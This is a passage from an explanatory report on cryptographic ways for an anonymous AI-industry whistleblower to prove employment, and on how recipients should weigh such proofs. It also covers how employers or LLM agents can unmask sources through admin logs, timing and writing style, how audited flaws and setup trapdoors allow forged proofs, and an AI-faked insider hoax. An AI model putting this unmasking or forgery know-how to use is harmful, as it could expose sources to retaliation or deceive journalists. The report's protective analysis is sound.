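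A company's staff directory is short enough for Orrery to make a request for every person in it, and if managers already suspect five people, they need only five requests. The servers could require proof that the person asking controls the mailbox. This would keep out strangers but not Orrery, whose mail server can sign an email in Dana's name or read a confirmation code sent to her. Londhe and colleagues assume in their security analysis that the mail servers at both ends are honest, which is reasonable when someone is proving a payment but not when the source's employer runs one of the servers.

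For a single report, Dana can leave the nullifier out. The nonprofit then can't tell whether two reports about the same failed test came from two employees or from one employee with two emails, so it should not count them as two sources.

### Flawed circuits, setups and keys

A forged proof looks just like a genuine one, and the recipient can't check the email for odd wording or a wrong date. A mistake in the circuit or the checking software is therefore more dangerous than it would be if people could see the email.

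Auditors have found several mistakes in ZK Email's code. In April 2024, three consultants from zkSecurity spent two weeks reviewing it. They found, among other problems, that the pattern-matching code could reveal more of the text than the part that matched, which in Dana's case might include her name. The project fixed all the concrete high- and medium-severity problems, but zkSecurity still recommended substantially changing the pattern-matching library and auditing it again.

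Zellic's *ZK Email Comprehensive Security Assessment* (August 2024) listed a way to bypass proof verification and reported that part of the project still lacked the fixes from the earlier pattern-matching audit. ZK Email counted one critical and four high-impact issues in the report and said it had fixed them all.

Two later audits covered a newer version of the code, written in the Noir language. Veridise's *Mach34* describes one from November 2024. The other, Consensys Diligence's *ZK Email Noir* (2024), notes that a library's security also depends on how developers use it. A newsroom that wrote its own pattern could therefore introduce errors even if the library's code is sound. All these audits are older than the code used in the 2026 measurements.

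Serious errors still turn up elsewhere. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026) describes a flaw in the proof software behind a cryptocurrency worth about $60 million. The checking program used four numbers from the prover without confirming them, so a cheat could choose values that made any false statement pass. On the live network, that would have let someone create unlimited coins. A similar flaw in an email checker could let an attacker falsely prove that any number of reports came from Orrery employees.

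Another weakness of Groth16 is that each circuit needs its own setup, which produces the keys for making and checking proofs along with a secret value called the trapdoor. Anyone who keeps the trapdoor can make valid proofs of false statements. Organisers usually share the setup among many people, so that cheating would require all of them to cooperate. But if a website redesigns its confirmation email, the developer may have to write a new pattern, which requires another setup with Groth16 but not with UltraHonk.

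The recipient also has to know that the public key in the proof belongs to the right domain, because the circuit shows only that the signature matches the key. If the nonprofit accepted a key that a forger had generated, the forger's proof would still pass verification. Matter Labs' *ZKEmail Security Review* found faulty logic that let someone bypass the check on a domain's key.

Domains change their keys every six months to two years, by ZK Email's estimate, and most don't sign their DNS entries with DNSSEC. ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* describes a collection of about a million keys, which the project finds by asking users to contribute the key labels from their inboxes. A recipient could look up an old Orrery key there. But the archive doesn't yet save DNSSEC signatures, so the recipient would have to trust the archive even if Orrery used DNSSEC.

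ZK Email treats an old key as valid forever unless someone publishes the matching secret key. If Orrery published its expired secret keys, an outsider could forge a backdated email and build a valid proof from it, so the recipient should have the proof timestamped on the day it arrives.

### Who can check a proof, and who uses them

Most journalists couldn't check an 805-byte proof without help. They would need the checking software, the key for that particular circuit, the domain's public key, and someone who can read the pattern and confirm that it tests for an Orrery address. ZK Email normally leaves the check to a program on the Ethereum blockchain, where an UltraHonk proof costs about six times as much to check as a Groth16 one. A website could run the check and display a green tick, but readers would then be trusting whoever runs it. A newsroom would do better to ask two or three unconnected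 specialists to run the open-source software themselves, which they can do without knowing who Dana is.

The working applications that ZK Email names have purposes other than verifying insider reports. ZKP2P lets people exchange money on the payment app Venmo for a digital currency, and Email Wallet lets them send funds by email. The closest to Dana's case is Nozee, an anonymous message board that shows only the domain of a user's email address. Nozee adapted the method to login tokens, which websites issue when someone signs in with a work account. ZK Email mentions whistleblowing as a possible use but names no newsroom or group of AI insiders that has adopted its proofs.

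Before anyone wrote in, a nonprofit that wanted to accept these proofs would have to choose a circuit, pay for an audit, publish instructions that a worried engineer could follow on her own laptop, and start saving the public keys of AI developers and of the websites whose emails it planned to accept.

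## Proofs from logins, web pages, networks and key lists

Besides having a work email address, Dana signs in to websites with her work account, lists Orrery as her employer on LinkedIn, and connects her laptop to the company network on office days. Developers have built proofs of employment from each of these. Another method needs only a list of employees' public keys, though somebody would have to publish it.

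### Signing in with Google

When Dana clicks "Sign in with Google" on a website, Google sends the site a token, a short signed text with her name, email address and the time. StealthNote, an anonymous message board, turns such a token into a proof that the author of a post belongs to a company. It works for companies that run their staff accounts on Google Workspace, the business version of Google's services.

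The method depends on a field in the token called the nonce. A website can put any text there when a sign-in begins, normally to stop someone from reusing an old token. Google copies the text into the token and signs it with everything else. As mempirate (2025) explained, this lets a user tie their Google identity to any data they like. Dana would post as follows:

1. Her browser creates a temporary pair of keys and hashes the public one.
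2. She signs in with her Orrery account, and the site passes the hash to Google as the nonce.
3. Google returns a signed token that contains her address and the nonce.
4. Her browser makes a zero-knowledge proof that Google signed the token, that the address ends in orrery.example, and that the nonce matches her temporary public key.
5. She signs her post with the temporary secret key and sends it to StealthNote with the proof.

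StealthNote's server checks the proof and confirms that the public key in it is Google's. Readers can repeat the check in their own browsers. The proof can be checked anywhere, so Dana could also give it directly to a journalist.

Lisa A. wrote that the nonce holds a hash of the message, but mempirate and Ecosyste.ms' *Verified Anonymous SNS*, about an app derived from StealthNote, describe it as holding the temporary key. If it holds the key, Dana can answer a question the next day without signing in again, as long as the key hasn't expired. But anyone who sees the same key on two posts knows that one person wrote both.

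Mopro, a project that brings zero-knowledge proofs to phones, measured the time to make a StealthNote proof at 37 seconds in a browser and 2.6 seconds in an app on an iPhone 16 Pro. Emails can be much longer than tokens, and the ZK Email team wrote in *SPP2*, a funding application, that some emails needed more memory than a browser allows. The team now offers to make those proofs on a server, so that they don't depend on the browser's memory, but a source should avoid this option.

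### Nozee's version

StealthNote was inspired by *Nozee* (Guo and Chung, 2023), which used a token from OpenAI. Guo and Chung had looked at several websites and found that only OpenAI's token was easy to extract and contained the user's email address. Dana would have signed in to ChatGPT with her Orrery account, and a browser extension would have copied the token from the traffic. OpenAI's login provider, Auth0, signed the tokens, so an OpenAI employee would have proved their employment with a token from their own employer's login system.

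Relying on OpenAI's token also shrank the anonymity set. Guo and Chung pointed out that this set includes only colleagues who use the same login server.

Nozee's circuit had three public inputs: the domain, the signer's public key and the time. None of them depended on the post, so readers had to trust Nozee's server to match each proof with the right post. StealthNote's use of the nonce fixes this problem. Nozee's proofs also used Groth16, and only the team had contributed to the setup, so the team could have kept the trapdoor and forged proofs. Guo and Chung disclosed this themselves and called Nozee a proof of concept.

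The extension also handed the token to Nozee's page as part of the web address. Browsers usually keep addresses in their history, and they send that part of an address to the website unless the programmer prevents it. The proof hid Dana's email address from readers, but the token contained it in readable form.

*Today’s Ring Signatures and Related Tools* notes that StealthNote's host can censor posts because it runs the website. Nozee's team could delete harmful posts from its database, but its software also copied each post to IPFS, a public file-sharing network, so anyone could display it again.

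### What Google and the administrator can see

Google knows which account signs in to which website. If the nonce were a plain hash of the temporary key, and Google kept the nonces, Google could hash the key on each published post and find the account that made it. Cryptocurrency wallet systems that use the same method prevent this by including a random number in the hash. *Keyless Blockchain* (Zhao, Sodani and colleagues, 2025) did so to hide information from outside services. A recipient who recommends a login-based tool should confirm that it has this protection.

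Orrery could find Dana without the nonce. According to Google's *Access Evaluation log events*, a Workspace administrator can search a log that gives the user's email address, the app's name, the time and the network address. The example entry is for a sign-in that requested only basic profile information, which is all that StealthNote needs. A search for "StealthNote" could list every employee who had used it recently. The log wouldn't show what they wrote, but the list might be short enough to make Dana easy to identify.

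A company may also learn of a sign-in without searching its logs. Google's *OAuth log events* explains how administrators can set up alerts, and Detection.FYI's *First Time Seen Google Workspace OAuth Login from Third-Party Application* is a ready-made rule for spotting an unfamiliar app. By default, Google lets employees sign in to any third-party app, but administrators can block every app they haven't approved. Google's activity reports go back 180 days at most, but an older sign-in could still turn up if the company exports and keeps its logs.

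Google DeepMind belongs to Google, which issues the tokens. Google could find any employee who had used StealthNote, and could also sign a token for an employee who doesn't exist. Other companies can't forge Google's signature, but they can create an account for an invented employee and sign in with it.

A valid proof shows that someone controlled a Google account with an Orrery address when they signed in. Google also lets people open personal accounts with non-Gmail addresses, and such an account could still work after its owner leaves the job. The token has a separate field for the organisation that runs the account, but the StealthNote circuit that mempirate described takes the domain from the email address. A circuit for reports would do better to check that field too.

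### Web pages and the notary

Suppose Dana's LinkedIn account lists a work address that LinkedIn has verified. A screenshot of this proves little, and neither does a recording of the encrypted traffic. Dana's browser and LinkedIn's server share the keys that encrypt the traffic, so Dana could use them to fabricate a reply from LinkedIn. Websites could prevent this by signing their pages. A standard for this exists, but mempirate thought sites were unlikely to adopt it soon.

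TLSNotary, an open-source tool, splits the key between the user and another party, the verifier. In a toy version where the key is 12, Dana holds 5 and the verifier holds 7. Their computers do the encryption together without revealing either number to the other side. Dana can't fabricate the website's reply during the session because she doesn't know the 7. Afterwards she can show the verifier some parts of the page and hide the rest.

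A journalist who is online at the time can be the verifier. According to TLSNotary (2026), she then doesn't have to trust anyone, although she still depends on LinkedIn's information being right. If the people who need convincing can't take part, a third party called a notary acts as verifier and signs a statement about the session. They then have to trust the notary, because a dishonest one could tell Dana the 7, and the two could fabricate any page they liked.

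TLSNotary also has a mode in which the traffic passes through the verifier's computer. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, the same rule against collusion applies, and an attacker can fool the verifier by redirecting the verifier's connection to an impostor server.

In the standard mode, the verifier doesn't learn by default which website the user visited, according to TLSNotary's *Server identity privacy*. But a verifier connected directly to Dana's computer would normally see her network address, so Dana should connect away from her home and office, or use software such as Tor that hides the address.

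Harvard's lab put TLSNotary into a browser plugin. Dana verifies her work address on LinkedIn, if she hasn't already, then opens LinkedIn with the plugin running. The plugin produces a signed statement that her account lists a verified Orrery address, and according to the lab, it doesn't collect her name. GitHub also verifies addresses and could serve the same purpose.

The proof has to come from a page that only the account's owner can see, such as the settings page. If a plugin relied on Dana's public profile, an outsider could load that page, hide her name and claim to be an Orrery employee.

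Orrery would see little of this. LinkedIn normally confirms a work address by emailing it, and Orrery's mail server could log that message. But the message would look far less suspicious than one from a whistleblowing service, since LinkedIn claims more than 100 million verified members, according to Stewardson's *LinkedIn's user verification sets the bar. Now regulators must raise it*. If Dana verified her address two years ago, she can make the proof at home without sending anything new through Orrery's systems. This is the plugin's main advantage over the grocery list and StealthNote.

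A LinkedIn proof may be out of date. The lab describes its email methods as showing current or former ownership of an address. A recipient should therefore take a LinkedIn proof to mean that the sender works or worked at Orrery, unless the page also shows when LinkedIn last checked. Microsoft's staff face the further problem that Microsoft owns LinkedIn.

The plugin is also far from finished. The lab and Psst worked together for four months in 2025, and Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* calls the results prototypes. In 2024 TLSNotary warned people not to use its software in production. The software has progressed since, and PSE's *TLSNotary* puts the roadmap to version 1.0 at 75% complete. But PSE has paused work on full support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of the web's encryption standard, so the software may not work with websites that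 accept only that version.

### The company network

The lab's other method checks a visitor's network address instead of an account. A website can see the network address of each visitor, and traffic from a large company's offices often comes from addresses registered to that company. The lab's prototype lets a server run by Psst check whether a visitor's address belongs to the company they name. It disguises the connection so that someone watching the company's network can't see that an employee has contacted Psst.

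The server never receives a name or an email address. If 1,000 people share Orrery's office address, the server can't tell Dana from the other 999. Of the existing methods, this one gives the recipient the least information about her.

Connecting from a company's office network address is also weak evidence of employment. A contractor, job candidate or visiting supplier might pass if their laptop shares that address. An employee working from home would fail unless she connected through the company's network. A start-up in a shared building may have no address of its own. For cloud providers such as Google, the tool would have to distinguish office addresses from those of rented servers, or any customer could pass as an employee.

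Nobody signs a network address, so a server can't prove to anyone else which address it saw. A newspaper that Psst contacts has to trust Psst about the address Psst's server saw, as it would have to trust any intermediary.

The method also requires Dana to contact a whistleblowing service from inside the company network, which newsrooms commonly advise against. The disguise protects her from someone watching the network, but it wouldn't help if Orrery had installed monitoring software on her work laptop. It might also fail if Orrery's security team used the lab's published code to find a way to recognise disguised connections.

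### A ring of three

Rivest, Shamir and Tauman invented ring signatures in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001). In their example, a cabinet minister wants to convince a journalist that a leak came from a member of the cabinet without revealing which one. The minister combines a secret key with the other members' public keys to produce a signature that any member of the cabinet could have made. The others don't have to agree to this or even know about it.

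Suppose Ben, Chloe and Dana work at Orrery and have the public numbers 15, 55 and 33. Anyone can cube a number and find the remainder after dividing by Chloe's 55, but with real keys, only Chloe can work backwards from a remainder to a number that produces it. The fingerprint of Dana's report is 8. The calculation passes round the ring from one person to the next, and between people it mixes in the report by multiplying by 3, adding 8 and keeping the last digit. A real system would use a proper hash for this step, and the version below simplifies the original design in other ways too.

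Dana's signature consists of a starting value, 5, and one number for each person: 4, 3 and 14. The recipient checks it like this:

| Person | Value in | Number in signature | Cube plus value in | Remainder | Value out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (15) | 5 | 4 | 64 + 5 = 69 | 9 | 5 |
| Chloe (55) | 5 | 3 | 27 + 5 = 32 | 32 | 4 |
| Dana (33) | 4 | 14 | 2,744 + 4 = 2,748 | 9 | 5 |

The last value is 5, the same as the starting value, so the ring closes and the signature is valid. If someone changed the report so that its fingerprint became 9, the same numbers would end on 8 and the check would fail.

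Dana made the signature in three steps:

1. She picked a remainder for her own row at random, 9. The mixing rule turns it into 35, so the value that goes to Ben is 5.
2. She picked random numbers for Ben and Chloe, 4 and 3, and worked through their rows. This brought the value 4 to her own row.
3. To get from 4 to her chosen 9, she needed a number whose cube leaves 5 after division by 33. Her keys are those of the earlier signature example, so her secret key, 7, again turns the 5 into 14.

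If the keys were real-sized, an outsider couldn't complete the last step. Ben could have produced the same signature by starting from his own row and using his own secret key. Even if Orrery seized all three secret keys, it couldn't tell from the signature who had made it.

For the same reason, the recipient can't tell whether two ring signatures came from one person or two. Linkable ring signatures add a tag that stays the same each time the same person signs, much like a nullifier. But the tag depends on the signer's secret key, so an employer that obtained the keys could work out whose tag it was.

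### Whose keys go in the ring

Dana can include only people whose public keys she can find. If she and four outspoken colleagues are the only employees with keys, the ring has five members, so Orrery has only five people to suspect.

The recipient also needs to know that every key in the ring belongs to an employee. An outsider could create a single key, claim that it was Ben's, and use it to close the ring and sign as "someone at Orrery". The recipient therefore needs a complete list of employees' keys from a reliable source.

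Such lists are rare. According to *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools*, the only substantial use of ring signatures is in Monero, a cryptocurrency whose keys aren't tied to real people's names. The writer had built a Mac app for ring signatures and expected a long struggle to get people to use it. Nostr, a social network, looked more promising because every user already has a key. But it had only a few thousand users, and nobody had formally audited the tool for making ring signatures with Nostr keys.

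To show how the tool works, the writer published a message that provably came from either the writer or Edward Snowden. Readers could easily guess that it came from the writer. A ring protects its signer only to the extent that the other members could plausibly have written the report.

People interested in AI safety have proposed that AI companies publish a list of their employees with a public key for each. Dana could download the list at home and sign her report on her own computer. She wouldn't have to log in anywhere or send anything from work, so Orrery's logs would contain no trace of the report. This comes closer than the other methods to the "verifiably anonymous process" that AI employees asked for in 2024.

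But the company would control the list, so it could invent an employee, as it could with signed email. If it generated its staff's keys and kept copies, it could use a real employee's key instead. It could also leave out contractors. A list of all staff would also help recruiters and foreign intelligence services, so a company could refuse to publish one for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing.

Whoever controls the list may be able to use it to search for the source. In *Wispy*, a design for anonymous posts in Signal group chats, Shroyer notes that a malicious moderator could ban honest members and so learn something about those who remain. If Orrery removed people from its list a few at a time and the anonymous reports stopped, it would have only a few suspects. Dana could avoid this by using an old copy of the list, if her recipient accepted it.

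A petition might be a better place to collect keys. If the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name had each added a public key, any of them could later have signed a report anonymously, as one of the signers from their company. But the organisers would have had to check each key, and an employer might well suspect people who had already signed a public letter.

### Group signatures

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst proposed group signatures in 1991, a decade before ring signatures. A group manager admits members and gives each one the means to sign. The recipient checks every signature against a single public key for the whole group, so nobody has to publish a list of employees.

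The manager can also open a signature and see who made it, so the method would be useless to Dana if Orrery were the manager. A nonprofit manager would be in much the same position as the lawyer who keeps a tipster's signed form for the SEC. It would also need some other way to check that members work at Orrery before admitting them, such as a badge or a work email. With a ring signature, nobody can identify the signer from the signature, whether the report is honest or not.

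*Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* also describes a system with a less powerful manager, who decides who can join but can't see who wrote which message. A nonprofit that ran such a group would know the names of its members but not which of them had sent a report.

### The methods compared

The table includes the two email methods. The trust column assumes the recipient isn't in the web session, and the traces column covers only what the employer might find.

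| Method | Whom the recipient must trust | Traces at the employer | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKIM email (grocery list) | The employer's mail server and whoever runs the verifying servers | A log entry for the sent email, and usually a copy | Public code and a live demonstration |
| ZK Email | The signing mail server, the circuit and the source of the domain's public key | The original email, if it passed through the employer's server | Working software, mostly for other uses |
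| Login token (StealthNote) | Google, the circuit and the employer's account administrator | A log entry with the employee's address, the app and the time | Working website, but only for companies on Google Workspace |
| Web page (LinkedIn with TLSNotary) | LinkedIn and the notary | Possibly an old confirmation email from LinkedIn | Prototype plugin; TLSNotary has yet to reach version 1.0 |
| Network address | Whoever runs the checking server | A disguised connection, and anything that monitoring software on the laptop records | Prototype |
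| Ring signature | Whoever compiled the list of keys | None, if the source signs on her own device | Unaudited tools and no lists of AI companies' staff |
| Group signature | The group's manager, who can also identify the signer | Depends on how the manager checks new members | Would need a manager and enrolled employees |

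## How much a proof of employment should change the recipient's mind

If any of these methods works, the nonprofit learns roughly that someone with access to an Orrery account, network or key sent the report. It still has to decide whether the model failed its spring test and whether managers hid the failure. Probability theory offers a standard way to work out how much the proof of access should change its view on those questions. The figures in the example below are invented unless a source is named.

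### From the proof to the claim

Suppose 1,000 people have written to the nonprofit claiming to work at Orrery, and 100 of them really did. The odds that a new sender is an employee are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that 90% of the real employees supply a proof of employment, and that 1% of the impostors manage to supply one too, perhaps with a borrowed account. An employee is therefore 90 times likelier than an impostor to supply a proof. The nonprofit multiplies the odds it started with by this number, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

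1/9 × 0.90/0.01 = 10

Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of about 91%. Counting gives the same answer, since 90 employees and 9 impostors sent proofs, and 90 out of 99 is about 91%.

If 60% of such employees' claims are accurate and every impostor's claim is false, then 54 of the 99 reports with a proof are true, or about 55%. Without the proof, the figure would be 6%. A better proof could add very little, because even one that no impostor could supply would only raise the figure to 60%.

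The benefit also depends on how many impostors there are. If Trapp is right that they are rare, and 800 of the 1,000 senders are genuine, a claim is already 48% likely to be true without a proof and just under 60% likely with one. Proofs are therefore most useful on open web forms and public forums, where anyone can pose as an employee.

A missing proof should usually count for little, because most of the tools are prototypes and Dana may not want to leave a trace in Orrery's logs. If only 5% of real employees supply a proof, almost 10% of the messages without one still come from employees, which is close to the nonprofit's starting estimate. If 90% supplied one, that share would fall to about 1%.

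The 60% matters more than the quality of the proof and is harder to find out. The closest real figures are in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received through their internal channels in 2025. The median organisation confirmed, at least in part, 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. NAVEX sells reporting systems, and its figures leave out cases that closed for lack of information. Employers judged the reports they received, which may lower the rate when a report accuses managers. The gap between named and anonymous reports doesn't necessarily mean that anonymous reporters lie more often, because investigators may find it harder to ask them questions.

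The rates also vary by subject. Employers confirmed 69% of reports about product quality and safety, but only 16% of those about retaliation. If the nonprofit used a rate of 34% instead of 60%, the probability that Dana's claim is true would be about 31% after her proof, and if it used 69%, the probability would be about 63%.

### What the proof leaves open

In the example, 36 of the 90 employees who sent a proof made a claim that was wrong. The proof doesn't help the nonprofit work out which ones, and there are several ways for a report with a valid proof to mislead:

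- Dana may be mistaken, for example because nobody told her about a rerun.
- She may be repeating what a colleague told her.
- She may be malicious. An employee who wants to hurt her manager can invent a story, or tell a true one and leave out the part that clears him.
- The report may be a plant that a loyal employee sent on Orrery's behalf.
- Someone else may be using her account, in which case the sender is one of the nine impostors.

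Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, analysed over two million internal reports at publicly traded US companies and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on second-hand reports than first-hand ones. Their experiments suggested that managers suspect first-hand reporters of self-interest and assume that people only pass on legitimate concerns. These findings show what managers believe, but those beliefs may be wrong. In an earlier summary of related work, *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, Stubben and Welch (2019) presumed that first-hand information about a given event is more accurate. The nonprofit shouldn't dismiss a second-hand report, but it should try to reach the person who saw the result.

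Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, offer some reassurance about malice and ignorance. At least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied apparently acted for moral reasons, and at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. But they drew their cases from lists of notable whistleblowers, and all the tips had succeeded, so people who sent false or confused tips had little chance of being included.

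### A second report

Suppose a second message about the test arrives, and that such a message is four times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. After Dana's proof, the odds that her claim is true are 54 to 45, or 1.2 to 1. Multiplying by 4 gives 4.8 to 1, or about 83%. The second message also raises the probability that Dana is an employee from 91% to about 97%, because every impostor's claim is false in this example. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, has a similar example in which witnesses report the colour of a ball. When a second witness agrees with the first, the probability that the first told the truth rises from 85% to 95%.

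This works only if the second message is independent of Dana's. If its author just repeated her report, the message was equally likely to arrive whether the claim was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim's probability stays at 55%. The nineteenth-century mathematician Cournot, in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (2019 translation), combined two witnesses on the condition that whatever leads one into truth or error is completely independent of what influences the other. Two engineers who misread the same chart fail this condition even if they have never spoken, because their errors have the same source.

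Even a modest chance that a second report isn't independent makes it much weaker evidence. Suppose an independent second report would arrive 40% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. Now add a 30% chance, in either case, that Dana writes again under another name or gets a friend to do it. A second report then arrives 58% of the time if the claim is true and 37% if it is false. The ratio falls to about 1.6, and the probability that the claim is true rises only to 65% instead of 83%. This matters because a nonprofit can't detect repeat senders when the proofs carry no nullifier.

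Unusual details can make up for some of this. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), on evidence in court, points out that two witnesses who independently tell the same strange story can be worth more than the sum of their separate testimonies, since two liars would be unlikely to invent the same thing. If both messages to the nonprofit mention that someone cancelled a rerun of "eval 7" an hour before its scheduled start, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But it could be the result of copying, so the nonprofit should give the detail this weight only if it has kept Dana's version private.

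Cournot noted that when two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other, their testimonies cancel out and the weight of a third witness's testimony is unchanged. If a colleague with equal access tells the nonprofit that the rerun took place, the probability of the claim falls from 83% back to 55%.

According to ASML, Psst's digital safe holds encrypted disclosures until enough matching ones arrive, so that nobody has to come forward alone. Reports match if they concern the same company and type of issue, such as "AI safety", so two reports about Orrery could match while describing unrelated events. A threshold also gives a determined source a reason to produce the missing report herself. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) uses a game-theoretic model of accusations and finds that witnesses' reports stay credible when the chance of conviction rises in proportion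 to the number of accusers. A nonprofit could apply this by giving each report some weight instead of waiting for a fixed number.

### What a role costs the source

Dana could make her report more convincing by proving that she had access to the test results, or that she attended the meeting where managers decided to leave them out. Suppose Orrery has grown to 4,000 staff, of whom 60 could see the results and five were in the meeting. Orrery would then be close in size to OpenAI, which had about 4,500 staff in July according to Palazzolo's chart *OpenAI* (2026). Suppose also that claims like Dana's are accurate 60% of the time when they come from any employee, 75% when they come from someone with access and 85% when they come from someone in the meeting.

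| What Dana proves | People who fit | Bits left to identify her | Chance that her claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| She works at Orrery | 4,000 | 12.0 | 55% |
| She had access to the results | 60 | 5.9 | 68% |
| She was in the meeting | 5 | 2.3 | 77% |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits a group in half. Finding one person among 4,000 takes about 12 such questions, because halving 4,000 twelve times leaves about one. If everyone in a group is equally likely to be the source, the number of bits needed to identify the source is the base-2 logarithm of the group's size.

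If Dana proves that she was in the meeting, the recipient's confidence in her claim rises by 22 percentage points, but she loses almost 10 of her 12 bits of anonymity. An independent second report would raise that confidence by 28 points and reveal nothing more about her, although its author would also be at risk.

With five suspects, Orrery may not need to identify the source. *Riposte* (2015), a paper on the design of an anonymous messaging system, describes a "punish-them-all" attack, in which an employer retaliates against all ten people when a whistleblower is hidden among only ten. Dismissing five safety researchers would be expensive and would probably make the news, but Orrery could leave all five out of the next meeting with few consequences for itself.

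### Topic, timing and style

Even if Dana proves only that she works at Orrery, a report about what a manager said in the meeting points to the five people who were there. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed cases published by a British whistleblowing charity and found that in most of them only a few people, and sometimes only one, had known the information. It concluded that anonymity technology wouldn't help much in such cases.

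Small companies offer even less cover. At a start-up with 30 employees, a perfect proof of employment leaves fewer than five bits of uncertainty about who the source is, and perhaps three people work on safety. The median organisation in Beri and Baker's cases had about 38,000 employees, more than eight times as many as OpenAI. Rapid hiring doesn't solve the problem. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, describes a plan to add thousands of people, but nobody who joins in the autumn could have attended a meeting in the spring.

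A report that arrives the day after the meeting narrows the group further, because only those present and the people they told that evening could have written it. After a month, the story may have spread to 50 people. Waiting protects Dana, but the public may be using the model in the meantime.

Her writing style can also identify her. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews that had never been public, all written for the machine-learning conference ICML 2020. Accuracy depended on how much of the author's writing the model had seen in training. Many researchers at AI developers have published papers and reviewed for such conferences, so they are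 unusually exposed.

People who have published little are, for now, safer from being identified by their writing. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 unpublished words but could not identify friends who had written little under their own names. For one friend, it guessed two other members of the same chat group. A reader suspected that the model guessed Piper because she was known for such tests. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported a successful repeat with a passage from another journalist's 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data.

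An employer can identify a source by writing style more easily than a stranger can, because it has a list of suspects and years of their emails. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested an AI agent on news articles. With a prepared database of known writers, the agent's shortlist of 20 included the true author 78% of the time, compared with 1.2% without the database. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a method that picked the right author from ten candidates about 85% of the time, using one writing sample for each. If the remaining 15% probability is spread evenly over the other nine candidates, the uncertainty falls from 3.3 bits to about 1.1, roughly that of a choice between two equally likely people. Those samples were blogs and film reviews, and a short, formal memo may be harder to attribute.

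What a person writes about is often enough to identify them, without any analysis of style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent profiles summarised from the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 67% of the users, at $1 to $4 each. About one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. These users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide. The agent also appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from interviews about their past research.

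Dana can reduce the risk by having someone else rewrite her report. Zhang and Zhang found that rewriting guided by the agent's reasons for its guess made authors harder to identify. She should not use Orrery's AI model for this. Rewriting would not change the facts in the report, which would still point to the same five people.

### Facts worth proving

Some facts about a source reveal less about their identity than others. If 3,600 of Orrery's 4,000 employees worked there at some point during the spring, proving that Dana was one of them reveals about 0.15 bits about who she is, and it rules out people who left before the test. An exact start date could identify her on its own. If 400 people are senior, proving that she is one of them reveals 3.3 bits, and it doesn't distinguish the head of safety testing from the head of sales.

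Proof of the source's department is more useful, especially if the report already gives the department away. If Dana quotes results that only 60 people could see, Orrery learns little more from proof that she is one of them. The proof does rule out the possibility that someone outside the group heard the story and passed it on, which had protected her.

Current tools mostly can't prove such facts. StealthNote and the Harvard lab's tools prove only affiliation, and LinkedIn users type in their own job titles. The software behind ZK Email could in principle reveal a start date or department from a signed message that states it, such as one from an outside payroll provider, but someone would have to write and audit a circuit for that provider's emails. TLSNotary could do the same with a page from a staff directory, but Orrery might log that Dana opened it. A ring signature would work best, because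 if all 60 people with access had published keys, Dana could make a ring of exactly those people.

For now, a source who wants her role to count as evidence usually has to prove it to a person. If Dana proved to the nonprofit alone that she was in the meeting, the nonprofit would have the 77% claim, and Orrery would learn less about her than if she proved it publicly. Everyone else would have the 55% claim, unless they trusted the nonprofit's judgement.

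## Forged documents and invented insiders

Sources usually prove their role to another person by showing a badge and documents and answering questions. In January 2026 someone used AI to fake a badge and an internal document and sent them to reporters. One of the reporters, Casey Newton, wrote about how close he came to believing them. The hoax concerned food delivery, but similar fakes about an AI developer would be no harder to make.

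### The food-delivery hoax

On 2 January a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a 586-word confession. The writer claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a large, unnamed food-delivery company. He alleged that the company slowed down ordinary orders to make priority orders look faster, and that it charged customers a "regulatory response fee" that it spent on lobbying against drivers' unions. His main reason for leaving was a "desperation score". He wrote that drivers who accepted every badly paid order late at night got a high score, and that the software then stopped offering them better ones.

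The hoax received over 87,000 upvotes and about 5,000 comments on Reddit, and more than 36 million views on X, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax*. It was easy to believe because DoorDash had once taken drivers' tips and Uber had run a secret system for evading law enforcement. *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) reports that some news outlets treated the allegations as credible.

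Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, messaged the poster and offered to talk on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The poster replied nine minutes later. According to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, he said that other newsrooms had asked for more personal information than he would risk sharing. Newton promised to do his best to protect the poster's anonymity but asked him to prove his identity. The poster sent a photo of what looked like an Uber Eats badge with the name blurred.

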